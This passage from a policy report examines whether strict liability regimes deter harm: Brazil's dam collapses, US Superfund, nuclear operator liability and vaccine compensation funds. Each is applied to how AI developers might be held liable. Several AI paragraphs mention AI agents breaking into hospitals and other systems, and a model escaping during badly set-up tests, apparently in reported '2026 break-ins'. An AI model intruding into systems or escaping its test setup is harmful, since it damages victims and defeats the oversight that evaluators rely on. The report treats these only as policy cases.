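On 25 January 2019 another dam, at a Vale mine in Brumadinho, failed and killed 270 people. Vale owned half of Samarco and had by then spent more than three years dealing with claims over Mariana. This suggests that experience of enormous liability is not enough to make a company careful.

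Neither disaster shows that the doctrine had no effect, because nobody can count the dams that would have failed without it. We can also learn little from them about relaxing causation, because the source of the mud was obvious both times. O'Farrell held BHP liable for fault as well, so a negligence rule would also have exposed it to damages. The threat of liability may have failed to prevent the collapses because managers underestimated the chance of one, or because they expected to settle for less or to pay much later. BHP was still denying that it was a polluter almost ten years after Mariana.

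Both dams used the upstream method, in which each new level is built on waste deposited earlier. Brazil banned the method after Brumadinho, so liability alone would not explain a future drop in dam failures.

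## Did Superfund liability make firms handle waste more safely?

The federal Superfund law makes US firms pay to clean up toxic waste, often without proof that their waste caused the problem. Like Brazil's law, it applies nationwide, but many states also passed their own versions, some with strict liability and some with a fault rule, so researchers can compare states. The strict state laws probably reduced toxic accidents, but the evidence is weak and is more about removing the need to prove fault than the need to prove causation.

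### Who pays for a contaminated site

Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, known as Superfund, in December 1980, after the discovery of badly contaminated places such as Love Canal in New York. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can clean up a site and charge the responsible parties, or order them to do the work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025), the responsible parties are the site's current owners and operators, anyone who owned or operated it when the waste arrived, firms that arranged to dispose of their waste there, and transporters that chose the site.

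Courts have interpreted Superfund liability as strict, joint and several, and retroactive. A firm must pay even if it was careful, can owe the whole bill even if other firms contributed to the pollution, and is liable for waste it dumped before 1980. Liable firms pay for the clean-up, damage to natural resources and federal health studies, but not the medical costs of people who drank contaminated water.

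A party escapes Superfund liability if it proves that an act of God, an act of war or an unrelated third party was the only cause of the leak. If it blames a third party, it must also show that it took due care. Courts interpret all three defences narrowly, according to Rumsey and Daneker's *Defenses and Exceptions to Liability*. Superfund is slightly less strict than integral risk here, because a storm can be an excuse if it was the only cause.

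### Liability without tracing the waste

The leading case on current owners is *State of New York v. Shore Realty Corp*, a 1985 federal appeals court decision. Donald LeoGrande had set up Shore Realty to buy a small peninsula in New York and build condominiums on it. Nearly 700,000 gallons of hazardous chemicals were on the site, some in corroded and leaking drums. Neither LeoGrande nor the company had produced or transported any of it. But the company's consultant had warned of a "potential time bomb" and estimated that clean-up and monitoring would cost from $650,000 to more than $1 million. Shore asked the state to waive its liability, the state refused, and Shore bought the land anyway.

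Shore argued that it had not caused the waste to be there or to leak. Oakes held that the law makes current owners liable "without regard to causation". An early House bill had covered only people who "caused or contributed to" a release, and Congress had replaced those words with the list of responsible groups. Oakes added that the defences would be pointless if the government had to prove causation.

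The rule is slightly different for firms that sent waste to a site. In *United States v. Monsanto* (1988), another federal appeals court held that the government did not have to trace the leaking chemicals back to each firm. It only had to show that the firm had sent hazardous waste to the site and that the site contained substances of the same kind when it leaked. Tracing is usually impossible once chemicals from many firms have leaked and mixed.

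Superfund still requires some causal link, because the government's clean-up costs must result from a leak or the threat of one. A firm can avoid joint liability by proving that its waste could not have contributed to the contamination. Superfund therefore makes firms that sent waste disprove causation, and holds current owners liable whether or not they caused the contamination, unless they can prove one of the defences.

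### Paying for bankrupt neighbours

A firm that pays for a whole Superfund cleanup can sue the other responsible parties for their shares, but it cannot collect from any that have disappeared or gone bankrupt. This risk can give a firm more reason to make a shared site safer. Suppose ten factories send equal amounts of waste to a landfill that has a 20 percent chance of leaking, and a leak would cost $10 million to clean up. A $300,000 inspection would lead to repairs that halve the risk, saving $1 million on average. If each factory expects to pay a tenth of the bill, it would save only $100,000, so none would pay for the inspection alone. But a factory that expects the other nine to be bankrupt would pay for it, because it would save the full $1 million.

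The same rule can also make one firm pay for harm it could not have prevented. The Supreme Court limited that risk in *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009). Brown & Bryant, a chemical distributor in Arvin, California, had spilled pesticides on its own land and on a neighbouring plot that it leased from two railways. By 1989 it was insolvent. The state and federal governments had spent more than $8 million on the site by 1998 and wanted payment from the railways and from Shell, which had supplied two of the pesticides.

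The trial judge calculated the railways' share by multiplying three figures. Their plot made up 19 percent of the site, Brown & Bryant had leased it for 45 percent of the time it was in business, and the two chemicals that mattered on that plot accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. The result was roughly 6 percent, which the judge raised by half to 9 percent to allow for error. An appeals court thought the evidence too rough and held the railways liable for everything, but the Supreme Court restored the 9 percent. Defendants still have to prove a reasonable basis for dividing the harm, but they do not need exact records.

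*Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009), a note by the law firm Goodwin, called the ruling a stark shift away from joint and several liability. The ruling left the government with a large "orphan share", the part of the cleanup bill for which no solvent party is liable.

A 9 percent share of liability gave the railways about the right incentive. Spills on their land had caused no more than a tenth of the contamination, so refusing the lease would have prevented little more than that. The formula used to set the share was less satisfactory because it relied on the size of the plot and the length of the lease, which stay the same however closely a landlord supervises its tenant. As with a fixed market share, a landlord that takes more care receives only a fraction of the benefit.

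Dividing the bill was also slow. EPA ordered the railways to start work in 1991. The trial took six weeks in 1999, the judge ruled four years later with 507 separate findings, and the Supreme Court decided the case in 2009. The judge said neither the governments nor the defendants had offered helpful arguments about how to divide the cost.

### Old waste and new waste

Superfund's retroactive liability could not deter dumping that had already happened. A company billed in 1990 for waste from 1965 pays the same amount however carefully it now runs its plants. Retroactive liability shifted the cost of old sites away from taxpayers, but it could affect later conduct only if firms concluded that future laws might also apply retroactively to what they were doing. Congress did not make all Superfund liability retroactive. Firms owe damages for harm to natural resources only for releases after the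 law took effect.

An old site can still leak, and its owner can act to stop the leaks. Shore's tenants added nearly 90,000 gallons of chemicals in the months after it bought the land, and Shore largely ignored the leaking drums until June 1984. Owner liability gives a buyer a reason to investigate a site, negotiate a lower price and stop the leaks. This incentive didn't work on Shore, which knew about the danger before it bought the land.

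Such broad liability also discouraged useful activities, and Congress spent two decades adding exemptions. In 1986 it protected clean-up contractors, who feared becoming liable for the sites they were hired to fix. In 1996 it protected lenders that foreclosed on polluted property, and in 1999 it protected people who sent scrap for recycling. A 2002 law exempted parties that had sent less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solids to one of the worst sites. It also protected buyers who investigate a site before purchase and then take reasonable steps to control the contamination. The rule for those buyers is close to negligence, because they avoid clean-up liability by taking care.

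Superfund also pays for orphan sites from a trust fund, which Congress originally financed mainly with taxes on oil, chemicals and corporate income. In 1995 the oil tax was 9.7 cents a barrel, and the tax on most chemicals ranged from $0.22 to $4.87 a ton. These flat taxes gave firms no reason to be more careful. Oil companies paid even though the law generally excludes oil spills. The taxes expired at the end of 1995, and general government revenue replaced much of the lost money. Congress restored the chemical tax in 2021 and the oil tax in 2022 at higher rates, which still don't depend on each payer's safety.

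### What happened to toxic spills

Old dump sites reflect past practices, so economists who wanted to measure current behaviour looked at new accidents. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) uses chemical spills reported to EPA in every state from 1987 to 1995. Federal Superfund liability applied everywhere, but state laws differed for the many sites that did not qualify for the federal programme. The number of states imposing strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995, and the rest relied on negligence.

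Researchers found that, after adjusting for the amount of industry, states with strict liability generally had 30 to 70 percent more spills than states with negligence rules. Strict liability may have made firms careless, or states with serious spill problems may have been more likely to adopt it.

Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, tested the second explanation using the number of people injured in spills. They predicted each state's probability of adopting strict liability from factors such as past spills and injuries, the number of plants and residents' education. When they compared injuries using this probability instead of the state's actual law, the result reversed.

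| Method | Injuries under strict liability, compared with a similar state under negligence |
|---|---|
| Adjust for industry and other state characteristics | More than twice as many |
| Also adjust for lasting differences between states | About 40 percent more |
| Take account of why states adopted strict liability | About half as many |

Alberini and Austin concluded that states adopted strict liability because they had many spills, and that it then reduced the harm. In states with strict liability, injuries fell by about 10 percent over five years. The 10 percent estimate did not adjust for nationwide changes, so safety improvements across the country could account for some of the decline.

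The estimate that strict liability halved injuries relies on the strong assumption that the factors used to predict a state's law affect injuries only through that law, apart from effects the comparison already adjusts for. Past accidents almost certainly violate this assumption, because a state with dangerous plants last year probably still has them. This alone would tend to hide a benefit from strict liability. But education was also a predictor, and if less educated states had more dangerous industries for unrelated reasons, the method could make strict liability look better than it was. A few large accidents may also have strongly influenced the estimate, since the average was 13 injuries per state per year but the standard deviation was 54.

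Industry opinion was also divided. In a 1987 US General Accounting Office study quoted by Alberini and Austin, insurers complained that Superfund weakened the incentive to be careful because a firm's liability did not depend on its care. Some industry representatives replied that it had made companies more careful. The insurers were partly right about shared dumps, where a careful firm could still owe the whole cleanup bill, but wrong about plants where a firm could prevent its own spills.

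This evidence does not isolate the effect of relaxing causation. By 1995, 34 of the 40 states with strict liability also had joint and several liability, so their effects are hard to separate. The source of a leak inside a factory is usually obvious, whereas Superfund's looser causation rules matter most at dumps that many firms used. The studies are therefore mainly evidence about the choice between strict liability and negligence. For AI, they are most relevant to harms that are easy to trace, such as the 2026 break-ins.

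### Moving the danger to small firms

Strict liability may also have changed which firms did the dangerous work. In states with strict liability, a 1 percent increase in the number of plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with 1.24 percent more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no clear difference. In states with negligence rules, injuries instead rose with the number of larger plants, by 1.73 percent for each 1 percent increase. Alberini and Austin suspected that large companies were handing risky work to small ones that could not pay for a serious accident.

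For example, in 1973, before Superfund, Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two former Allied employees. The plant was soon covered in pesticide dust and illegally discharging Kepone into a river. EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 and never paid.

It is less clear that this became common. Alberini and Austin noted in 1998 that small plants made up about the same share of plants in states with and without strict liability. That share rose only from 67 to 70 percent between 1987 and 1995, even as more states adopted strict liability. In the final version of their second study, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), they suggested that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without becoming more numerous.

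Superfund blocks the simplest way for a factory to avoid liability, which is to pay a tiny haulier to take away its waste. The factory is still liable for arranging the disposal. Stricter penalties may help too. Among states with strict liability, those that could impose punitive damages on uncooperative firms had about a fifth fewer acid spills than otherwise similar states. So did those that made firms compensate victims.

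### What would carry over to AI

Suppose a startup builds a security-testing agent on a large developer's model, and the agent breaks into several hospitals. If a law modelled on Superfund made everyone in the chain jointly liable, the hospitals could collect the whole loss from the developer when the startup ran out of money. The developer would then have a reason to check what its customers were building and cut off the dangerous ones, just as a factory liable under Superfund has a reason to inspect the landfill it uses. It might also turn away small customers whose products were safe but who could not pay their share of a large claim. If anyone could download the model, the developer could not supervise its customers, so the law could influence only how safe the developer made the model and whether it released it.

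The wording of the law would matter, as Shell's part in the Arvin case shows. Shell knew that one of its pesticides often spilled during deliveries, and the trial judge held it responsible for 6 percent of the clean-up cost. The Supreme Court held that Shell owed nothing, because a supplier "arranges" disposal only if it intends the disposal. Shell had tried to reduce spills with safety manuals, inspections and discounts for safer equipment. An AI developer with a published usage policy could similarly argue that it did not intend customers to misuse its model, unless the law named developers as a responsible group.

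Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, pointed out that Shell had helped create the problem. It had switched from shipping in drums to requiring bulk storage because it was cheaper, and it had specified the equipment for transferring the chemical. AI developers make comparable choices when they decide whether to keep a model on their own servers or let customers run it themselves. If they pay nothing for harm from the cheaper option, they have little reason to consider that harm when they choose.

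A cloud company that rented computers to the startup would be in the same position as the railways. Under Superfund's owner rule, it could be liable because it owned the computers. But if courts set its share of the liability by the number of computers and the length of the contract, monitoring the startup would not reduce that share.

Retroactive liability would be least useful for models already released for download, because developers cannot recall the copies. A 2027 law covering models from 2024 could not improve the testing done before their release. It might still make developers withdraw or repair old models that they run on their own servers, since they control those models much as Shore controlled its leaking drums. It would also give a company buying another developer a reason to examine the models it was acquiring.

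Congress would probably need exemptions like Superfund's for clean-up contractors. Otherwise, an outside evaluator that runs a dangerous model to test it might count as an operator and owe the full cost of an escape. Superfund still holds clean-up contractors liable under federal law for their own negligence. A similar limit on the exemption for AI evaluators would make sense, since several of the 2026 break-ins began in tests that companies had set up badly.

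## How does nuclear operator liability treat causation, and has it made reactors safer?

The operator of a nuclear reactor is strictly liable for an accident, in most countries even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. Victims do not have to work out which firm made the mistake, but they still have to prove that the accident injured them. After Three Mile Island, the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, more than 2,000 people with tumours tried to prove this and failed. It is hard to tell whether these rules have made reactors safer, because governments also license and inspect reactors, and most governments cap what an operator can owe.

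### One firm to sue

In the 1950s governments wanted private companies to build reactors, but the companies feared that one accident could ruin them. Victims would also have had little hope of finding out whether the operator, the designer or a valve maker was at fault, because a reactor contains parts from many firms. The Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly in western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to countries worldwide, dealt with both problems. Many countries that joined neither treaty have similar laws.

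According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official explanation of the revised treaty, the operator is strictly liable and nobody else is liable to the victims, a rule known as channelling. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security. Its liability lasts for a limited time, and a country may cap the amount at or above the treaty's minimum. The explanation defends channelling on the ground that operators are best placed to keep their plants safe.

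The original Paris Convention, as reproduced by PNND, a network of legislators working on nuclear disarmament, makes the operator liable "upon proof that such loss or damage was caused by a nuclear incident". The revised treaty relaxes this requirement in one situation. If an ordinary fire and a radiation leak together ruin a farm and nobody can separate the damage, the whole loss counts as nuclear damage, so the operator pays for the fire's share too.

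Like a Brazilian polluter, a nuclear operator has few defenses. It does not pay for damage due to war, but the 2004 revision of the Paris Convention, in force since 2022, abolished an exemption for exceptional natural disasters. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights* reported that the revision covers 16 countries and lets people in some countries outside the treaty make claims. Victims can still run out of time to claim. The revised treaty allows 30 years for claims over death and injury and ten years for other losses, and some radiation-induced cancers take longer than 30 years to appear.

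The amounts vary widely. The table gives the figures for power reactors in six countries, taken from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026).

| Country | Most the operator can owe | Insurance or other security it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No limit | €2.5 billion |
| Japan | No limit | ¥120 billion |
| Netherlands | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |
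| Canada | C$1 billion | C$1 billion |
| France | €700 million | €700 million |
| Brazil | $5 million at the 1963 gold price | $235 million |

Brazil applies the old Vienna minimum, the value of about 143,000 ounces of gold. Even integral risk helps victims less if a cap stops them from collecting their whole loss.

### Every American reactor shares the bill

The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, before either treaty existed. At first a reactor owner bought $60 million of private insurance and the federal government covered the next $500 million. Congress amended the act in 1975, and the industry now provides the second layer of coverage.

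The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the two current layers of coverage. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, every large reactor in the country owes an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million. Owners owe these payments, called retrospective premiums, only after an accident. With 95 reactors taking part and a possible 5 percent surcharge, the two layers come to about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for any damage beyond that. In 2024 it extended the system by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

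Equal shares give the firm that had the accident little reason to limit the damage. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of harm. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors pay $100 million per reactor. The owner of the wrecked reactor pays the same as the owner of a faultless one. A precaution that reduced the harm by $1 billion would save that owner only about $10.5 million. Liability based on a fixed market share has the same weakness, and here the share is very small.

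The Act is also less strict than it is reputed to be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can declare a large release an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The operator then cannot argue that it was careful or that the victim was careless, and it cannot object that the claim came too late if the victim sued within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. But victims must still prove their injury, their financial loss and that the release caused both, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report that contractors wrote for the NRC.

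Unless the NRC declares an accident extraordinary, the operator can still defend itself by showing that it took due care. Most federal courts accept that it did if it kept radiation doses within federal limits. The NRC decided that the Three Mile Island accident was not extraordinary, so its victims had to sue under a rule closer to negligence.

### Two thousand tumours and no measured dose

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down and released radioactive material. Insurers quickly paid for losses whose cause was obvious. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, they advanced living expenses to evacuated families, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The total was about $71 million, which Arceneaux and colleagues divide into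 $42 million in claims payments and $29 million in expenses.

More than 2,000 residents also sued over tumours they blamed on the radiation. They named the utility and several of its suppliers, including the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, and a valve maker, Dresser. American law lets victims sue suppliers, but the operator's cover pays the damages no matter who is liable.

Under *In re TMI Litigation* (1999), a Third Circuit appeals court ruling, each resident had to prove that the plant released more radiation than federal rules allowed, that some of it reached them, and that it made them ill. The two sides picked ten typical plaintiffs to go first. These ten had no direct evidence of their doses, so they hired experts who tried to show exposure by other means, including soil samples, a study of trees and chromosome tests.

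The trial judge thought most of the experts were well qualified but found many of their methods unreliable, and excluded most of the evidence on radiation doses. Without it, the plaintiffs could not connect their tumours to the accident. The Third Circuit upheld the judgment against the ten plaintiffs but revived the other plaintiffs' claims, because it was not clear that they had agreed to rely on the same theory. In December 2002, the court rejected those claims too in *In re TMI Cases Consolidated II*, because they rested on the same deficient record.

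The residents may have been wrong about the cause, since Arceneaux and colleagues report that the accident had no detectable health effects. If so, the courts were right not to make the operator pay them. But people harmed by a larger accident would face the same obstacle. In a 2011 case, people who had cleaned up radioactive material proved they had been exposed but lost because they could not rule out other plausible causes. Courts have also refused to treat every exposure as a cause. Marshall Dennehey's *Expert unable to opine on causation or class-wide damages* reports that the Third Circuit rejected an expert's opinion on that ground in another cancer case.

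### Paying on a probability

Congress anticipated this problem in 1988, when it called for a presidential commission on compensation after a catastrophic accident. The commission reported in 1990 and considered several ways of handling claims for cancers that appear years later.

Suppose an accident exposes 10,000 people to radiation, and 4,200 of them develop cancer. Without the accident, 4,000 would have. The operator has therefore caused 200 cancers, though nobody can tell which. In the table, 1 stands for one patient's full loss.

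| Rule | Who receives money | What the operator pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof of causation | Nobody | 0 |
| Pay everyone exposed for the added risk | All 10,000, at 2 percent of a full loss | 200 |
| Pay every exposed person who develops cancer | 4,200 patients, in full | 4,200 |
| Pay patients in proportion to the probability | 4,200 patients, at 4.8 percent | 200 |
| The same, but nothing below a 20 percent probability | Nobody | 0 |

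The commission rejected payments for added risk because healthy people would receive a windfall and cancer patients far too little. It thought that paying every patient would cost too much and would charge the industry for cancers it had not caused. It concluded that requiring ordinary proof would defeat many deserving claims. It preferred to base compensation on the probability of causation, the chance that radiation caused a particular cancer. Official tables would estimate this from the patient's dose, age, sex and habits, the type of cancer and the time it took to appear. Patients would receive full compensation if radiation was the more likely cause, partial compensation if the probability was lower, and nothing below some minimum. Congress held hearings but took no further action, so state law still decides what a cancer patient must prove.

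The minimum would distort incentives in the same way as the ordinary standard of proof, as the last row of the table illustrates. Payments for added risk would charge the operator the right amount, and immediately rather than decades later, but the commission rejected them as unfair.

Britain has used the probability of causation to compensate nuclear workers since 1982, when employers and trade unions set up the Compensation Scheme for Radiation-Linked Diseases. A worker receives full payment if the probability that radiation at work caused the cancer is at least 50 percent. The scheme pays three-quarters of that amount for a probability of 40 to 50 percent, half for 30 to 40 percent, a quarter for 20 to 30 percent, and nothing below 20 percent. Employers fund the payments, so one that reduces its workers' doses can expect to pay less.

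The British scheme depends on employers' records of each worker's radiation dose. The residents around Three Mile Island had no such records, so they would probably have lost under that scheme too. Victims of an AI developer that kept no logs would be in the same position, unless the law presumed that the missing logs would have supported their claims.

The US Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 does not require the estimate. It covers uranium workers, participants in nuclear weapons tests and people who lived downwind of the tests. Claimants qualify by showing that they have a listed illness and worked or lived in a covered place during a covered period, and the law presumes that radiation caused the illness. The programme lapsed in 2024, and Congress revived and widened it in 2025, with payments of $100,000 for most claimants. The presumption has no effect on safety because the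 Treasury pays, decades after the tests.

### Unlimited liability at Fukushima

Japan does not cap a nuclear operator's liability. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Tokyo utility TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japanese law excuses an operator if an exceptionally grave natural disaster caused the damage, but the government did not accept that the exception applied, and TEPCO had to pay.

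Because the tsunami had devastated the same coast, compensation depended on why people had left. Tsunami victims who had not moved away received less than half the total sum awarded to people who fled the radiation, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*. A government committee published guidelines on the kinds of loss that TEPCO should treat as caused by the accident, including some lost sales of food that buyers avoided. Most claimants therefore did not have to argue about causation in court.

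TEPCO's compulsory cover was ¥120 billion. In 2023 the government estimated the total cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥23.4 trillion, almost 200 times as much. Compensation accounted for ¥9.2 trillion and dismantling the plant for ¥8 trillion, and most of the rest was for cleaning up land and storing the soil. TEPCO could not raise that much, so in 2011 the state created a body to finance the compensation, and TEPCO and the other nuclear utilities are repaying the money over decades. In 2012 the state took control of TEPCO with ¥1 trillion of new capital. Japanese law did not cap TEPCO's liability, but the result resembled the American arrangement, in which rival utilities share the bill and the state covers what they cannot.

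Unlimited liability did not lead TEPCO to build tsunami defences, the most important precaution. In 2008 its staff had an estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, far above the level the plant was built to withstand, but the company commissioned further study instead. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about ¥13 trillion. An appeals court overturned the order in 2025, so Japanese judges disagreed about how clear the warning had been.

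### India and the suppliers

India, where memories of the Bhopal disaster were still raw, departed from strict channelling in 2010. Its new nuclear law let an operator that had compensated victims recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment had caused the accident. American and French reactor makers objected, and none has built a plant there since. In December 2025 India replaced the law with the SHANTI Act, which opened the industry to private companies. An operator can now recover from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or if someone caused the damage intentionally. The new law also sets the operator's liability cap according to the size of the reactor, up to ₹30 billion. The cap was previously ₹15 billion for all power reactors.

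Shielding suppliers from liability need not make reactors more dangerous. Suppose a better valve costs $1 million more and prevents $5 million of expected harm. An operator that pays for accidents would pay the extra $1 million, so the supplier has a reason to make the valve even though it is not liable. This fails if the operator cannot tell a good valve from a bad one, or if a liability cap means the operator would not pay for most of the harm. India's new law lets operators demand a contractual right of recovery from suppliers, but a state or private operator in a hurry to obtain reactors might not insist on one. It is too early for evidence of the law's effects.

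For AI, it would matter a great deal which firm the law treated as the operator. If a hospital runs an agent built on a developer's model, channelling claims to the hospital would shield the developer, which knows most about the model's flaws. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes copying the nuclear design but channelling claims over AI catastrophes to the developer.

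### What the American cap is worth

Critics call Price-Anderson a subsidy because the industry does not pay for the worst accidents in full. Supporters reply that it guarantees victims money that ordinary lawsuits might not produce, or might produce more slowly. The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of a disaster, which nobody knows.

The damage at Fukushima exceeded $200 billion, about $184 billion more than the American cap. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of damage to a reactor core at 5 percent over ten years. If that figure is for all 94 reactors then operating, the chance is about one in 19,000 per reactor each year. The uncovered harm would then average roughly $1 million a year per reactor if one in ten such accidents were as costly as Fukushima, $10 million if all of them were, and $100,000 if one in a hundred were.

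Economists' estimates of the subsidy have varied almost as widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at $22 million a year per reactor under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected the method and reduced the figure to about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant. For comparison, the NRC puts the average insurance premium for a single-reactor site at about $1.1 million in 2025.

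The lower estimates are small compared with the several hundred million dollars of electricity that a large reactor sells each year. If those estimates are right, the cap can have had little effect on how many reactors companies wanted to run. The industry still regards the cap as a precondition for building new ones. The two positions are compatible if companies fear ruin rather than the average cost of accidents, and ruin is the fear that Congress set out to remove in 1957.

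The cap has a more direct effect on care. A precaution that would reduce the harm from an accident from $150 billion to $100 billion doesn't reduce the damages an operator owes, since both figures are far over the limit. The operator does gain from preventing the accident, but mostly because it avoids losing its plant and having to clean up the reactor. Cleaning up the ruined reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid in claims and legal costs, and the owner also lost the plant. An AI developer whose model breaks into a hospital's computers still has its data centres and its model, so its incentive to prevent the harm would depend more on liability.

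### Hostages of each other

After Three Mile Island, the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants and spreads good practice. It has real power. Trout describes how, when one utility ignored its warnings, INPO sent them to the company's board and the NRC, which led to the removal of the chief executive and the chief operating officer. The utilities' mutual property insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO. The companies that insure against claims by the public also send engineers to inspect plants. Because they have a monopoly, they need not worry that a rival will benefit from their advice. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in the 1990s for his book *Hostages of Each Other*, and other commentators have judged the institute very effective.

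The retrospective premiums make each owner pay for other owners' accidents, but they are too small to explain improvements in reactor safety. Assuming one core accident in ten is as bad as Fukushima, the chance of such a disaster somewhere in the American fleet is about 1 in 2,000 a year, and each reactor's expected premium is about $80,000 a year. A campaign that cut the risk at every other plant by a tenth would save an owner about $8,000 a year per reactor. When the utilities created INPO in 1979, an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for another owner's accident.

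Operators had more to fear from the public and the NRC than from damages claims. An accident at one company's reactor could have closed reactors across the country. Trout names peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation as the conditions that made self-regulation work. INPO is therefore better evidence for the value of a shared reputation, combined with the threat of regulation, than for the value of any rule on damages.

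### Liability or licensing?

Unplanned shutdowns at American reactors fell steeply in the two decades after Three Mile Island. During those years INPO raised its standards, the NRC tightened its rules, and the 1988 amendments raised the retrospective premium from $5 million to $63 million. Each change applied to the whole industry, so there are no exempt reactors to use as a comparison.

Comparing countries also cannot show which liability arrangement is safest. The three best-known reactor accidents happened under different arrangements. The United States capped liability, the Soviet Union had no comparable system when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and Japan's operators faced unlimited claims. Three accidents are too few to compare, especially since the reactors and regulators also differed.

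The Department of Energy (2023) says that its promise to pay the liabilities of the contractors who run its nuclear sites "supports nuclear safety practices and outcomes". On its own, such a promise would undermine safety, because the contractors do not pay for the harm. The same law lets the department fine contractors for safety violations, and their staff can face criminal charges for knowing and wilful ones. Any incentive to be careful comes from those penalties, which can apply even if no accident occurs.

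For ordinary releases, most American courts hold that a plant meets its duty of care if it obeys the federal dose limits, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little incentive beyond regulatory enforcement. Liability could do more if it covered dangers that the rules had missed and operators expected to pay for them.

Nuclear liability and reactor licensing may now start to change separately. Price-Anderson runs to 2065, while in July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). If the safety record of American reactors changes after that, licensing will be a more likely cause than liability.

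## Do compensation funds weaken the incentive to prevent harm?

A compensation fund can help people who never learn who harmed them. It weakens the incentive to prevent harm if every firm pays the same however safe it is, as American reactor owners do when they share the cost of an accident. The fund can preserve that incentive if each firm's levy rises with its own risk, or if the fund pays victims first and then collects from the firm that did the harm.

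A fund that bills injurers can preserve their incentive to take care even if it often fails to identify them. In the earlier example, spending $20 million a year on care halved the chance that a developer's AI model would cause a $1,000 million attack, from 10 percent to 5 percent. A flat levy gives the developer no reason to spend the money. If the fund also traces half of the attacks made through the model and bills the developer for them, care cuts the developer's expected bill from $50 million to $25 million, which saves more than the $20 million it costs. The developer would spend the money as long as the fund traced more than 40 percent of the attacks.

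Existing schemes differ widely in how much a payer gains by being safer.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who receives money | What the claimant must show | Does a safer payer pay less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine programme | Vaccine makers, per dose | Patients with vaccine injuries | A listed injury within a listed time, or ordinary proof | No |
| US state tank funds | Drivers, through a fuel tax, and tank owners, through a flat fee | Tank owners and their neighbours | A leak from a covered tank | No |
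| Japan's 1973 law | Factories, per unit of sulphur, and vehicle owners | Certified patients | A listed illness and a link to a polluted area | Yes, if it emits less sulphur |
| International oil spill funds | Oil importers, per tonne | Spill victims | That oil from a tanker caused the loss | No |
| US oil spill fund | Oil companies, per barrel, and then the spiller | Spill victims and clean-up agencies | That the spill caused the loss | Yes, if the fund finds the spiller |
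| Workers' compensation | Employers | Injured workers | That the injury arose from work | Yes, mainly for large employers |
| No-fault car insurance | Each driver's own insurer | The people it insures | An accident and an injury | Only partly |

### A flat tax on vaccines

In the 1970s and 1980s, many American parents sued over vaccine injuries. Some manufacturers left the market and the others raised their prices, so in 1986 Congress limited manufacturers' liability and created a programme to compensate victims. A tax of $0.75 on each dose finances the awards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). Victims must apply to the programme before they can sue a manufacturer for more than $1,000, and the law generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects.

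Victims must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused their injury, but the Vaccine Injury Table makes this much easier. For each vaccine, it lists certain injuries and the period in which the first symptom must appear. If a patient's injury matches the table, the programme usually presumes that the vaccine caused it. Anyone else must present a medical theory, a logical chain of cause and effect, and plausible timing. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that the programme had decided 25,026 petitions by September 2025 and found 48 percent of them eligible for payment.

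The tax that funds the US vaccine injury programme gives manufacturers no reason to make vaccines safer, because a vaccine that injures twice as many people as its rival carries the same tax per dose. In 2017 officials added shoulder injuries from vaccination to the programme's injury table. These usually result from a badly placed injection, so the nurse or pharmacist giving it is best able to prevent them. The programme shields nurses and pharmacists from liability too, and uses the tax on manufacturers to pay the victim.

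Vaccines have nevertheless become safer. In 2000, for example, the United States finished replacing an oral polio vaccine that had paralysed about eight people a year. Public health officials brought about the change by recommending the safer vaccine. Regulators also license each vaccine and monitor its side effects, and the compensation programme has found fewer than two compensable injuries per million doses since 2006. A flat levy can therefore work alongside a strong regulator, but the vaccine programme does not show that it would be harmless in an industry without one.

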